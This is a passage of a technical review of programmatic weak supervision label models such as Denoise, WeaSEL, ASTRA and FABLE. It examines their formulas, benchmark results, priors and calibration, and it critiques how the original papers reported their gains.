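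A few gold labels in each cluster would expose most of these errors. If a source is right 30% of the time and votes on 20 labeled inputs from the cluster, it has a 95% chance of being wrong on more than half of them. Liger's development sets were large enough for such a check on some tasks. Spam had 120 gold labels for two clusters, although a rule that votes on a sixth of the comments would vote on only about ten labeled comments in each cluster. Chen and colleagues used these labels to tune the system and did not report how the estimated accuracies compared with the true ones in any cluster.

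## Neural networks that weight each source on each example

Liger's accuracy estimates are constant within each cluster and change abruptly at cluster borders. A neural network can instead compute a weight for every source on every input. It still shares information across inputs, since the same parameters produce all the weights, but it needs no clusters. Without gold labels, there is no record of which sources were right, so it is difficult to find a training signal for the network.

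### Attention weights that average out

Ren, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification*, built an early system of this kind, known as Denoise. A small attention network scores source j on text i from the source's vote ỹᵢⱼ and the text's BERT embedding Bᵢ:

score = W₂ᵀ tanh(W₁(ỹᵢⱼ + Bᵢ)),

where W₁ and W₂ are parameters that the network learns. A softmax over all the sources turns the scores into weights, and Denoise then sets the weights of abstaining sources to zero.

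One of the paper's examples is a negative restaurant review that complains of greasy calamari but praises the service. Two rules vote "positive" because of the words "pleased" and "friendly", and one votes "negative" because of "awful". The positive votes each have a weight of 0.1074 and the negative vote has a weight of 0.2482, so the negative vote outweighs the other two combined and the label is correct.

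The two positive rules have the same weight to four decimal places because the formula contains nothing that identifies the source. Any two sources that cast the same vote on the same text therefore get the same weight. With the formula as written, the network can learn to give negative votes more weight on this kind of text, but it can't learn that one positive rule is more reliable than another.

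Denoise also loses most of the variation in source weights between texts when it makes training labels. It averages each source's weight over all the texts that have votes and relabels the texts using these fixed averages. It then trains both a text classifier and the attention network, which produces the text-dependent weights, to reproduce the new labels.

Across five tasks, Denoise averaged 86.5% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for a classifier trained on majority-vote labels. Self-training, in which the classifier also learns from its own predictions on texts without votes, accounts for 7.4 points of the difference, and the attention network accounts for the other 3.5. Ren and colleagues did not test a version with one fixed weight per source, so the 3.5 points may not come from adjusting the weights to each text.

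### How WeaSEL computes and trains its weights

Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *End-to-End Weak Supervision*, introduced WeaSEL, which trains two networks together. The end model reads only the input x and predicts its label. The encoder reads both x and the list of votes v, and gives each of the m sources a score eᵢ(x, v). A softmax turns the scores into weights:

θ(x, v) = τ₂ · softmax(τ₁ · e(x, v)).

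The weights sum to a constant τ₂, which is √m in the main experiments. The constant τ₁ controls how unevenly the encoder distributes that sum. As τ₁ approaches 0, the weights become equal, while a large τ₁ gives almost all the weight to the source with the highest score.

The weights then go into a vote. For two classes, with votes of +1 or −1 and 0 for an abstention,

log-odds of y = +1: Σ vᵢ · θᵢ(x, v).

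This is the weighted vote of the standard label model, with θᵢ in place of log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]. The formula can also include the share of each class, but Rühling Cachay and colleagues left that term out in their experiments.

During training, the encoder's label is the target for the end model, and the end model's prediction is the target for the encoder. Each update treats the target as a constant, as if it were a gold label. Letting the target change during the update lowered F1 by 5.9 to 7.3 points on the four tasks where this was tested.

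In the earlier two-region example, sources 1 and 2 vote positive on an input in region B, while source 3, the most accurate one there, votes negative. An untrained encoder gives all three roughly the same weight, √3/3 ≈ 0.58, so the log-odds of a positive label are 0.58 + 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.58, and its probability is 0.64.

The end model may already predict a negative label from this input's features, because the sources' random errors in region B partly cancel out over many similar inputs. If the end model gives the input a 0.2 probability of being positive, the encoder's cross-entropy loss is 0.91, and training reduces it by raising the score of source 3. With scores of 0, 0 and 1.39, the weights become 0.29, 0.29 and 1.15, the encoder's probability of a positive label falls to 0.36, and its loss falls to 0.56. Meanwhile, the end model's probability moves from 0.2 towards the encoder's label.

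The value 0.36 happens to be the correct probability from the earlier example, but nothing in training keeps the encoder's label there. If the end model kept predicting 0.2, further training would push the label towards 0.2.

### Why the encoder outputs weights

If the encoder instead predicted the label directly, the two networks could agree perfectly by labeling every input positive, or by labeling long comments as spam and short ones as ham. Training rewards only agreement, so it could not rule out these solutions.

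WeaSEL avoids the simplest ones by building the encoder's label out of the votes. All weights are positive, so if every vote is for "spam", the label must lean towards spam. Before any training, the label is close to an equal-weight vote, which is usually better than chance. When Rühling Cachay and colleagues allowed negative weights, F1 on the four tasks fell from between 77 and 87 to between 67 and 72. The drawback of positive weights is that if a source is right only 30% of the time on some inputs, the encoder can ignore its votes there but can't reverse them.

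Training can still collapse in other ways. A keyword rule depends only on the text, so an end model that reads the text can learn to predict the rule's votes. If the encoder puts all its weight on that rule wherever the rule votes, the two networks can agree perfectly on those texts even if the rule is inaccurate.

Rühling Cachay and colleagues observed degenerate solutions only after training for too long. They recommend early stopping based on a small validation set with gold labels. For users without one, they suggest setting τ₁ to at most 1/3, which spreads the weight over several sources and prevented collapse on all their datasets. They describe the drop in performance as small, but with τ₁ at 1/4, F1 fell from 77.3 to 73.9 on one task and from 86.8 to 84.5 on another.

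### Results on five tasks

The main experiments covered the Spouse task, telling professors from teachers by their biographies (ProfTeacher), and judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and product reviews (Amazon). IMDB appears twice, with different sets of sources. The table gives the F1 of an end model trained on each method's labels. "Triplet mean" is a variant of the triplet method that averages over many triplets.

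| | Sources | Majority vote | Snorkel | Triplet mean | WeaSEL, untrained encoder | WeaSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 9 | 40.7 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 46.4 | 52.0 |
| ProfTeacher | 99 | 85.4 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 83.5 | 87.0 |
| IMDB | 136 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| IMDB | 12 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 77.2 |
| Amazon | 175 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 86.6 |

WeaSEL scored highest on four of the five tasks, and training the encoder added 3.7 points on average. The paper highlights WeaSEL's 6.1-point lead over Snorkel on Amazon, but majority vote did better than Snorkel there, and WeaSEL beat it by 2.4 points. Averaged over all five tasks, WeaSEL beat the best of the three baselines by 1.7 points.

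These scores also depend on gold labels. Rühling Cachay and colleagues used validation sets of 250 to 2,811 labeled examples to choose settings, decide when to stop training and set the threshold between the classes. An end model trained only on Amazon's 500 validation labels scored 84.2, the same as one trained on the majority vote of 175 sources.

WeaSEL was also tested on LabelMe, a set of 1,000 photographs labeled by 59 crowd workers, with an average of 2.55 labels per image. With the usual cross-entropy loss, WeaSEL's accuracy was 82.5%, slightly below Snorkel's 82.9%. With a loss based on mutual information, which other researchers had designed for crowdsourcing, WeaSEL reached 86.4% and Snorkel 85.2%. Changing the loss affected accuracy more than changing the label model did. On the other tasks, the same loss lowered WeaSEL's scores by up to 3.4 points.

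### Removing the input from the encoder

Rühling Cachay and colleagues also trained an encoder that takes only the votes as input. This experiment is the most directly relevant to input-dependent accuracy. The table compares this encoder with the full system and with a linear encoder, which has no hidden layers. The values are F1 means and standard deviations over five runs.

| | Full WeaSEL | No input features | Linear encoder |
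|---|---|---|---|
| ProfTeacher | 86.8 ± 0.4 | 85.6 ± 1.6 | 81.9 ± 0.7 |
| IMDB, 136 sources | 82.1 ± 0.7 | 82.1 ± 0.5 | 80.0 ± 0.6 |
| IMDB, 12 sources | 77.3 ± 0.5 | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 73.2 ± 0.6 |
| Amazon | 86.6 ± 0.5 | 86.6 ± 0.4 | 82.6 ± 0.5 |

Removing the features made no difference on two tasks. The paper gives the largest loss as 1.2 points, on ProfTeacher, although its table also shows a loss of 1.4 on IMDB with 12 sources. On Amazon, WeaSEL's lead over majority vote was just as large without the review's features. Making the encoder linear reduced performance much more, so the benefit comes mainly from combining the votes flexibly and training the two networks together.

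The experiment shows that WeaSEL's scores are poor evidence that a network can learn where each source fails, but it doesn't prove that each source's accuracy is the same across examples. When 136 keyword rules each vote or abstain, the pattern of votes already reveals many of the words in the review, and an encoder given only the votes can use that information. Twelve rules reveal much less, which may be why the loss is largest with twelve. The end model also takes the features as input, so some of their information about the label reaches the final classifier even when the encoder ignores them.

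### Copies of a bad source

Two further tests concern sources with shared errors, whose accuracy the triplet formula overestimates. In the first, Rühling Cachay and colleagues took an IMDB rule that votes "positive" on reviews containing "excellent" and is right 80% of the time. They changed its abstentions to negative votes and added up to ten copies of the altered rule to the 12 real sources. WeaSEL's F1 did not fall, while the scores of Snorkel and the triplet methods dropped quickly.

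They call this source adversarial, but it is probably a little better than chance. Let q be the share of reviews that contain "excellent". Half of all IMDB reviews are positive, so if the altered rule kept its positive votes, its correct positive votes cover 0.8q of the reviews and its correct negative votes cover 0.5 − 0.2q, for an overall accuracy of 0.5 + 0.6q. The test shows that WeaSEL can cope with many copies of a weak source, but not that it can cope with one that is usually wrong. It is still useful evidence about collapse, because the end model could have learned to imitate the rule. Early stopping on 250 gold labels may have helped prevent that.

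In the second test, one source gave the true label for every ProfTeacher biography and another voted at random. With up to 2,000 copies of the random source, WeaSEL matched an end model trained on the true labels, at an AUC of 0.967. AUC measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives. The other methods scored about 0.5, the score expected by chance. When the random sources were independent instead of copies, WeaSEL still recovered the true labels with ten of them, while the other methods failed with three.

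This test suits WeaSEL's training method. An end model can't predict coin flips from a biography, so the two networks' predictions can match only if the encoder gives its weight to the accurate source. Errors that can be predicted from the text are more dangerous. If most of the sources label comments by the same misleading writing style, the end model can learn the style too, and its predictions will lead the encoder to give those sources more weight. Neither test included such a case.

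### What the weights mean

The weights θ add up to √m on every input, so a source can gain weight only if another loses it. Rühling Cachay and colleagues call θ a set of accuracy scores, but the weights can show only which source the encoder favors on an input, not whether that source is accurate there.

The problem is clearest when all the sources vote and agree. With three positive votes, WeaSEL's log-odds are √3 and its probability is 0.85, whatever weights the encoder assigns. The correct probability is 0.997 in region A of the two-region example and 0.90 in region B, and it would be 0.50 in a region where all three sources were guessing.

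Abstentions partly solve this problem. The softmax also gives weight to sources that abstain, and that weight adds nothing to the vote, so the encoder can make a label less certain by moving weight to them. A user who read the weights as accuracies would then conclude that a source that gave no answer was the most accurate.

The weights also depend on the votes, so a source's weight on an input can change when another source changes its vote, even though the first source's accuracy on similar inputs stays the same.

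Training also does not determine the scale of the weights. On the Amazon dataset, Rühling Cachay and colleagues tried weights that summed to 1, 13.2 (the square root of 175) and 175. If the encoder gave all the weight to one source, the probability of that source's label would be 0.73 in the first case and almost exactly 1 in the other two. Yet F1 was 84.3, 86.6 and 85.7. Because they set the classification threshold on gold labels, it would be hard to tell from F1 whether the labels were too confident.

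The difference between weights and accuracies is even clearer in a later paper, *Fusing Conditional Submodular GAN and Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Shubham, Sastry and AP, 2023), which uses WeaSEL-style weights between 0 and 1 and calls them accuracy parameters. Early in training, an extra loss pulls all the weights towards 0.5, so the system starts out as a majority vote. If the weights were accuracies, a value of 0.5 would mean that every source was guessing and that none of the votes should count.

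A probability is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency. For example, labels given a probability of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. Even label models built to output probabilities are often miscalibrated. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) studied 39 datasets with human annotators. When used as a probability, the share of votes for a label tended to be too low, while the probabilities from Dawid-Skene and two other models tended to be too high. They prove that the Bayesian vote is calibrated if its assumptions about the data hold, so the overconfidence suggests that those assumptions are often wrong.

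*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that, like WeaSEL, train a classifier together with a model of the annotators. Some improved F1 over majority vote on six crowdsourced datasets, but none significantly improved both F1 and calibration. The methods with the best F1 seemed to be miscalibrated. A high F1 for the end model therefore doesn't show that its probabilities, or the weights behind them, are right.

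A user with some gold labels can rescale the final probabilities. The usual technique, temperature scaling, fits one number that makes all of them more or less extreme. In Singer and colleagues' study, it lowered the average calibration error of majority vote from 12.0% to 10.6%, and to 8.5% when they first averaged the outputs of several label models. But a single number can't correct labels that are overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

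### Weights that can all be zero

ASTRA, the system in *Self-Training with Weak Supervision*, lets each weight vary independently between 0 and 1. It first trains a classifier, the student, on a few gold labels alone. The student then predicts a label for every unlabeled input, and these predictions serve as an additional source, which is useful for inputs that no rule labels.

A second network, the teacher, decides how far to trust each source. It turns the student's internal representation h of the input into a vector f(h) and compares it with a learned vector eⱼ for rule j:

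aⱼ = σ(f(h) · eⱼ).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If n rules vote on the input, the teacher's label is

q = [Σ aⱼqⱼ + aₛp + aᵤu] / (n + 1).

Here qⱼ assigns probability 1 to the class that rule j votes for, p is the student's prediction and aₛ is the student's weight. The last term, u, gives every class the same probability. Its weight, aᵤ = n + 1 − Σaⱼ − aₛ, increases as the teacher gives less weight to the rules and the student. The result is an equal-weight vote if the rules and the student all have weight 1, and the uniform distribution if they all have weight 0. The formula can therefore express that no source is reliable on the input.

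One of the paper's examples comes close to this. The task is to choose which of six types of answer the question "What is the percentage of water content in the human body?" calls for. The teacher gives zero weight to the student and to two of the three rules, and 0.2 to the rule that votes "number". The uniform term has a weight of 3.8, so the probability of "number" is (0.2 + 3.8/6)/4 ≈ 0.21, compared with 0.16 for each of the others. The most probable type is correct, but the label is barely more informative than a guess.

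The training objective discourages such doubt. On unlabeled inputs, it minimizes the entropy of q, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. If two sources agree, the entropy is lowest when both have a weight of 1, whether or not they are right. If they disagree, it is lowest when one has a weight of 1 and the other 0, and it is equally low whichever source gets the 1. Only the loss on the gold labels, which penalizes wrong answers, can train the teacher to lower the weights of sources that agree. The labeled set has 68 gold labels for six types of question, so it will lack many kinds of error.

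In another example from the paper, a rule labels any question containing "what" as "description". The teacher gives this rule a weight of 1 on "What is an atom?", where it is right, and 0 on "What currency do they use in Brazil?", where it is wrong. But the teacher also gives full weight to the student's wrong answer to "What is a baby turkey called?" and to a rule that wrongly treats the name of President Johnson's reform program as a person. A source with a weight of 1 can therefore still be wrong, and the paper doesn't compare the weights with observed accuracy.

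The table gives F1 for SMS, MIT-R and Spouse and accuracy for the rest. All the methods had the same gold training labels.

| | Gold labels only | Self-training, no rules | Snorkel, then gold labels | Learned coverage | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 66.5 | 71.1 | 65.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| SMS | 93.3 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 92.2 | 95.3 |
| YouTube | 91.0 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Census | 75.8 | 78.6 | 79.1 | 80.5 | 83.1 |
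| MIT-R | 74.7 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Spouse | 47.9 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 49.8 | 62.3 |

ASTRA scored highest on all six tasks. It beat learned coverage by an average of 4.3 points, or 2.7 excluding Spouse. On SMS, self-training without rules came within 0.2 points of ASTRA, so the rules contributed little there.

ASTRA's ablations cover five of the tasks. Removing the student from the teacher's sources lowered the average score from 88.1 to 85.3, and removing the entropy term lowered it to 86.9. No ablation kept each rule's weight fixed across inputs, so the ablations don't measure the value of input-dependent weights. ASTRA's lead over Snorkel doesn't isolate that value either, because ASTRA also learns from inputs on which no rule votes.

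### Later systems

Shubham and colleagues trained the source weights together with an image generator. The resulting labels were 1.3 to 7.4 points more accurate than a majority vote on all seven image datasets they tested. Dawid-Skene's confusion matrices, which ignore the image, produced even more accurate labels on one of the seven.

Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025) address the shortage of votes in *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* by training a network on labeled data from related tasks. The network embeds each example of a new task in a space where a statistical model can estimate the annotators' abilities from a few votes. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), the sources are several language models, and the classifier that combines them takes the content into account.

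*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) estimates, without gold labels, how far to trust GPT-3.5's labels in each part of a citation network, then compares the estimates with the true labels. In one cluster of 206 papers, the estimated trust for one class was only 0.20. The true labels showed that 109 of the papers belonged to that class and 56 to another, which the study takes as confirmation that GPT-3.5 was unreliable there. However, this mix shows only that the two classes lie close together. GPT-3.5 could still have labeled most of the papers correctly, and a direct test would count its errors.

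*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that a language model's answer is right, using the model's internal activations just after it answers. Gold labels from a related dataset are used to determine which training answers were right. Because the network scores a single source, its estimate can't rank sources against each other, and it can be low on every input in a region.

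Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that after training on one set of multiple-choice questions, the network had an average calibration error of 3 percentage points on other sets and 11 to 14 points on mathematics problems. On one mathematics dataset, only 69% of the answers it rated most likely to be correct were correct. The estimates also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

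## A mixture of label models chosen by the input's features

WeaSEL and Denoise, the neural systems in the previous section, depend on gold labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Song and Ratner, 2022) introduces FABLE, a statistical label model designed to take the input into account without gold labels. FABLE assumes that the sources have a few distinct patterns of error, and it uses an input's features to estimate which pattern applies to that input.

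### Subtypes within a class

FABLE builds on Bayesian classifier combination, an extension of Dawid and Skene's model. The basic version, iBCC, gives each source one confusion matrix and assumes that the sources err independently once the true label is fixed. It adds a prior, which works like a set of imaginary votes. Suppose a source's prior for spam comments contains four correct votes and one wrong one, and its real votes on spam are estimated to be three correct and one wrong. The estimated hit rate is (4 + 3)/(5 + 4) ≈ 0.78, compared with 0.75 from the real votes alone. With thousands of real votes, such a small prior would have little effect.

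Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, relaxed the independence assumption. Their model, EBCC, splits each class into M subtypes and gives every source separate answer probabilities for each subtype. Spam comments, for example, might divide into those with links and those that ask people to visit a channel. A rule that looks for "http" would have a high hit rate on the first kind and a low one on the second. For class k, the probability of a set of votes is

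Pr(votes | y = k) = Σₘ πₖₘ · Πⱼ Pr(vⱼ | y = k, subtype m),

where vⱼ is the vote of source j and πₖₘ is the share of class k that belongs to subtype m. The sources err independently within a subtype, but their errors can be correlated over the whole class, as in the two-region example. On 17 crowdsourced datasets, EBCC had the highest mean accuracy in a comparison of ten methods.

EBCC never reads the input, so the shares πₖₘ are the same everywhere.

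### How features select a subtype

FABLE keeps the subtypes but gives each input its own weights. For every class k and subtype m, it learns a function whose value at input i is fᵢₖₘ. A higher value makes the subtype more likely there:

πᵢₖₘ = σ(fᵢₖₘ) / Σ σ(fᵢⱼₙ),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the sum runs over all classes j and all their subtypes n.

The functions follow a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. FABLE bases the correlation between the values at two inputs on the cosine similarity of their features. For text, these features are embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. If the values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the value at one input is 2, the expected value is 1.8 at an input with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.4 at an input with a similarity of 0.2. Similar inputs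 therefore get similar subtype weights, which lead to similar patterns of errors.

The two-region example shows what this does to a label. Let each class have two subtypes, A and B, with the accuracies of the two regions: 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three sources in A, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 in B. Sources 1 and 2 vote positive and source 3 votes negative. In subtype A, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162 if the label is positive and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.008 if it is negative. In subtype B, the two probabilities are 0.072 and 0.128. If w is the weight of B and the classes are balanced, the odds of a positive label are

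[0.162(1 − w) + 0.072w] / [0.008(1 − w) + 0.128w].

EBCC would use w = 0.5 for every input, which gives a probability of 0.63. Suppose FABLE's learned f is 2 for subtype B and −2 for subtype A, for both classes, at some input in region B. The table shows the results for that input and two others with the same votes.

| | Similarity to first input | Weight of subtype B | Probability of a positive label |
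|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Close neighbor | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Distant input | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Once w exceeds 0.73, the most probable label becomes negative, which is correct in region B. Liger gave the same result only when at least about 94% of a cluster's inputs came from B, because it fits one accuracy per source to the whole cluster. A mixture models the two accuracy patterns separately.

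This calculation assumes that the accuracies are known, but the votes alone would not be enough to estimate them. A single accuracy per source fits the votes in this example exactly, so using two subtypes would not improve EBCC's fit. Sources 1 and 2 agree on 82% of the inputs in A and 52% of those in B, and FABLE could use the features to detect this difference if the two regions are far apart in the embedding space.

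The example also uses the same values of f for both classes, which FABLE does not require. Because the denominator covers the subtypes of every class, f can be higher for all the positive subtypes than for all the negative ones. This favors a positive label for the input regardless of the votes. As with Liger, better labels could therefore come from predicting the class directly, without knowledge of where the sources fail.

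### Fitting the model

FABLE uses variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is too hard to calculate with a simpler one. It starts from the majority vote, then repeatedly estimates the label and subtype of every input, the answer probabilities of every source, and the functions f, in that order. Updating the answer probabilities is easy, because the model only adds its estimated counts to the imaginary votes in the prior. Updating f is hard. Its prior is a normal distribution, and multiplying that by the formula for the weights gives a result with no simple form, partly because f also appears in the formula's denominator.

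Auxiliary variables avoid this problem. They are random quantities with no meaning in the task, and averaging over them gives back the original formula. One set removes the denominator through the identity 1/x = ∫ e^(−λx) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity. A second set, with Poisson distributions, turns the resulting exponentials into products of σ terms. A third set, with Pólya-Gamma distributions, expresses each σ as a mixture of bell-shaped curves. Once all these variables have values, f has a normal distribution again and its update has a closed formula.

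The computation still takes a lot of time and memory. Each update of f inverts one matrix for every subtype of every class, and each matrix has one row and one column per input. For AG News, a collection of 120,000 news articles on four topics, each matrix has 14.4 billion entries and takes up about 115 gigabytes in double precision. With three subtypes per class, each update requires 12 inversions. The time for an exact inversion grows with the cube of the number of inputs. FABLE instead approximates the inverse with the Lanczos algorithm, which uses a limited number of matrix-vector products and makes this step at least ten times faster. Zhang and colleagues still name scalability as the method's limitation.

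FABLE's prior is also unusually strong. For each source, class and subtype, the paper sets the number of imaginary correct votes to N × M × 1,000, where N is the number of inputs and M = 3, and the number of each kind of wrong vote to 1. For the YouTube dataset, which has 1,956 comments, the prior adds 5.9 million correct votes, while the data can add at most 1,956 wrong ones. If the code uses the values as printed, FABLE can never estimate that a source is less than 99.9% accurate in any subtype. A single vote then produces odds of roughly 3,000 to 1 or more for its label, unless the features or the class shares favor the other label. The paper evaluates only the F1 and accuracy of the final labels, and neither measure would reveal this overconfidence.

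Such a prior also moves the result towards a majority vote. Suppose a two-class model estimates that one source made 10 errors in 500 votes and another made 100 in 500. The usual weight is log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the source's estimated accuracy. This gives weights of 3.9 and 1.4, so one vote from the better source outweighs two votes from sources like the worse one. With FABLE's prior the weights are about 13.2 and 11.0, so the two votes outweigh the one.

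### When features help

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments on artificial data with four classes and two features. They wrote eight rules, two per class, each voting for its class when one of the features is close to the class average. In one experiment, they varied the dataset from 1,000 to 20,000 points. The accuracy of iBCC and EBCC fell as the data grew, while FABLE was as stable as majority vote and consistently more accurate.

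Their explanation is that EBCC gets stuck in poor solutions on large datasets, and that FABLE avoids them because similar inputs must share a pattern. The prior could also explain the result, because it grows in proportion to the dataset and so keeps FABLE near a majority vote at every size. The experiment did not test a version of FABLE with the same prior and no features, which would distinguish the two explanations.

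In the other experiment, the researchers tested when features are useful. For each rule, they took the points on which it votes and computed the distance correlation between the features and whether the vote was right. Distance correlation is 0 only if two quantities are independent, so it also detects nonlinear relationships that ordinary correlation can miss. They averaged it over the eight rules to get one number per dataset. Then they generated 50 datasets of 1,000 points, choosing the width of each rule's voting range at random, and compared this number with FABLE's gain over EBCC.

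The measure and the gain were positively correlated, with r = 0.469 in the results section. The introduction gives 0.496, apparently with two digits swapped. The correlation is statistically significant, but the measure accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the gain, and with 50 datasets the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.22 to 0.66. Widening a rule's range also changes its coverage, its average accuracy and its overlap with other rules, and the experiment did not hold any of these constant. Because each rule can vote for only one class, the measure will be high whenever the features predict the class among the points on which a rule votes.

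Zhang and colleagues offer the result as guidance on when to use a model like FABLE. A user needs gold labels to apply it, because it depends on knowing which votes are right. A modest labeled sample would probably be enough for sources that vote often.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) had already run a relevant test on real text in *WRENCH*, a benchmark of 22 datasets. They generated keyword rules for YouTube comments and Yelp reviews and selected those whose accuracy varied most between clusters of the data. Label models differed much more in performance on these rules than on the most accurate rules. Data programming, MeTaL and FlyingSquid did best, although all three assume uniform accuracy. None of the label models in that experiment used the input's features, and the FABLE paper did not repeat the experiment.

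### Eleven datasets without gold labels

The main comparison covers 11 classification datasets from WRENCH. Each method labeled whole datasets without gold labels for training or tuning, and every baseline used its default settings. The table gives F1 for the first seven datasets and accuracy for the other four. TREC is the question-sorting task from earlier sections, SemEval involves relations in web text, and ChemProt involves relations between chemicals and proteins.

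| | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | EBCC | WeaSEL | Denoise | FABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 72.2 | 70.3 | 74.2 | 68.0 | 83.6 | 74.0 |
| YouTube | 80.7 | 81.6 | 86.6 | 0.0 | 83.8 | 88.6 |
| SMS | 32.8 | 43.6 | 48.4 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 48.8 |
| CDR | 63.2 | 53.6 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| Yelp | 73.4 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Commercial | 84.2 | 88.3 | 76.4 | 0.0 | 87.7 | 86.6 |
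| Tennis | 83.8 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 77.3 | 19.7 | 83.6 |
| TREC | 52.4 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 27.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| SemEval | 78.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 30.2 | 67.1 | 74.3 |
| ChemProt | 48.0 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 31.8 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| AG News | 63.9 | 64.0 | 55.9 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 62.7 |

FABLE had the highest average, 68.55, followed by majority vote at 66.63. EBCC averaged 61.48. WeaSEL averaged 29.7 over all 11 datasets; the paper reports 46.66, which excludes the four on which it scored zero.

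FABLE's average lead over majority vote depends mostly on one dataset, SMS. FABLE won on six datasets and lost on five, and SMS accounts for almost three quarters of the total difference. Without SMS, the average lead is 0.6 points. Features can't explain the SMS result, because EBCC and iBCC, which don't use features, both scored 48.4 there. A more likely reason is that the rules vote on only about 40% of the messages. On the rest, majority vote has no votes to count, while a model that estimates the share of each class can infer that most messages are not spam.

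The lead over EBCC is larger, about 7 points, but nearly half of it comes from CDR, the task of finding chemicals that cause diseases. Zhang and colleagues examined EBCC's parameters there and found that one mixture weight was much higher than the others, so the model had not separated different patterns of error. They suspect this happened because two rules had very high coverage and so labeled many kinds of input. But using a single pattern cannot fully explain EBCC's score of 23.9, because Dawid-Skene has only one pattern per source and scored 53.6, more than twice as high.

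Almost all of the remaining gain over EBCC comes from Commercial, TREC, ChemProt and AG News. On these four datasets and CDR, EBCC scored at least five points below majority vote, while FABLE scored within 2.4 points of it. FABLE evidently prevents EBCC's failures. The features may be the reason, but a prior that keeps the model close to majority vote would produce the same pattern. EBCC also ran with its own defaults, so the two models may differ in more than the features.

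### Default settings and the neural methods

WeaSEL's scores suggest that it often gave every input the same label. An F1 of zero means it identified no positive input correctly. Its 66.7 on Yelp is the score a model would get by calling every review positive if half the reviews were positive, and its 25.0 on AG News is the accuracy of always choosing one of four equally common topics. These look like the degenerate solutions Rühling Cachay and colleagues saw after training WeaSEL for too long. Zhang and colleagues describe their settings as the defaults, which differ from the safer variant recommended for users without gold labels.

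Denoise did much better, and even without tuning it beat FABLE by almost 10 points on IMDB and almost 39 on SMS. Its average is lower only because it failed on Tennis. Over the other ten datasets, Denoise averaged 68.0 and FABLE 67.1. But a user without gold labels could not easily have known in advance that Denoise would fail on Tennis.

The comparison therefore shows what can happen when these neural methods are run unchanged and unchecked, not how well they can work without gold labels. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *crowd-hpo* for 13 methods of learning from crowd workers, on 35 variants of five datasets. For each method, they tried 50 configurations and chose among them using only the workers' noisy labels. The chosen settings consistently did better than the defaults and came fairly close to settings chosen with true labels. Tuning also changed how the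 methods ranked. On one set of news articles, tuning with clean labels moved one method from ninth place to first, while the method that had ranked first with default settings fell to fifth.

The 13 methods did not include WeaSEL or Denoise. When the sources are rules, noisy validation can also miss an input-dependent error that most of them share, because a model that reproduces the error will score well on their labels.

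Giving the neural methods a gold validation set would create a different imbalance. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Weaker Than You Think* that much of the success of weakly supervised methods comes from clean validation samples, and that training on those samples is a far more efficient way to use them. A fair comparison would give every method the same gold labels and include a classifier trained on them directly.

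### Majority vote in later benchmarks

There is no good evidence that feature-aware label models reliably beat majority vote at classification, mainly because later benchmarks have rarely tested them. *Local Boosting for Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports FABLE scores on seven datasets, but these were probably copied from FABLE's paper, since six are identical and the seventh differs by 0.3. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) includes EBCC as a baseline but not FABLE. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) compares five ways of combining votes, none of which uses the input's features.

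The BoxWRENCH benchmark has the same gap. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Stronger Than You Think* because they considered existing benchmarks too easy. Its tasks have up to 77 classes, uneven class sizes or specialized subject matter, and on many of them a classifier needs more than 1,000 gold labels to match one that also uses weak supervision. They compared majority vote, Dawid-Skene, Snorkel and FlyingSquid by training an end model on each method's labels and then fine-tuning it on gold labels. Majority vote and Dawid-Skene did best.

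The choice of label model mattered most for finding unfair clauses in terms of service. With 200 gold labels, the end model reached an F1 of 0.58 with majority vote, 0.57 with Dawid-Skene, 0.56 with Snorkel and 0.35 with FlyingSquid. The differences among the first three are within the noise. On chemical-protein relations and requests to a voice assistant, all four label models scored within a point of each other once the end model had all the available gold labels, and using gold labels alone did just as well. Even a much better label model would have made little difference there. The paper suggests testing newer label models.

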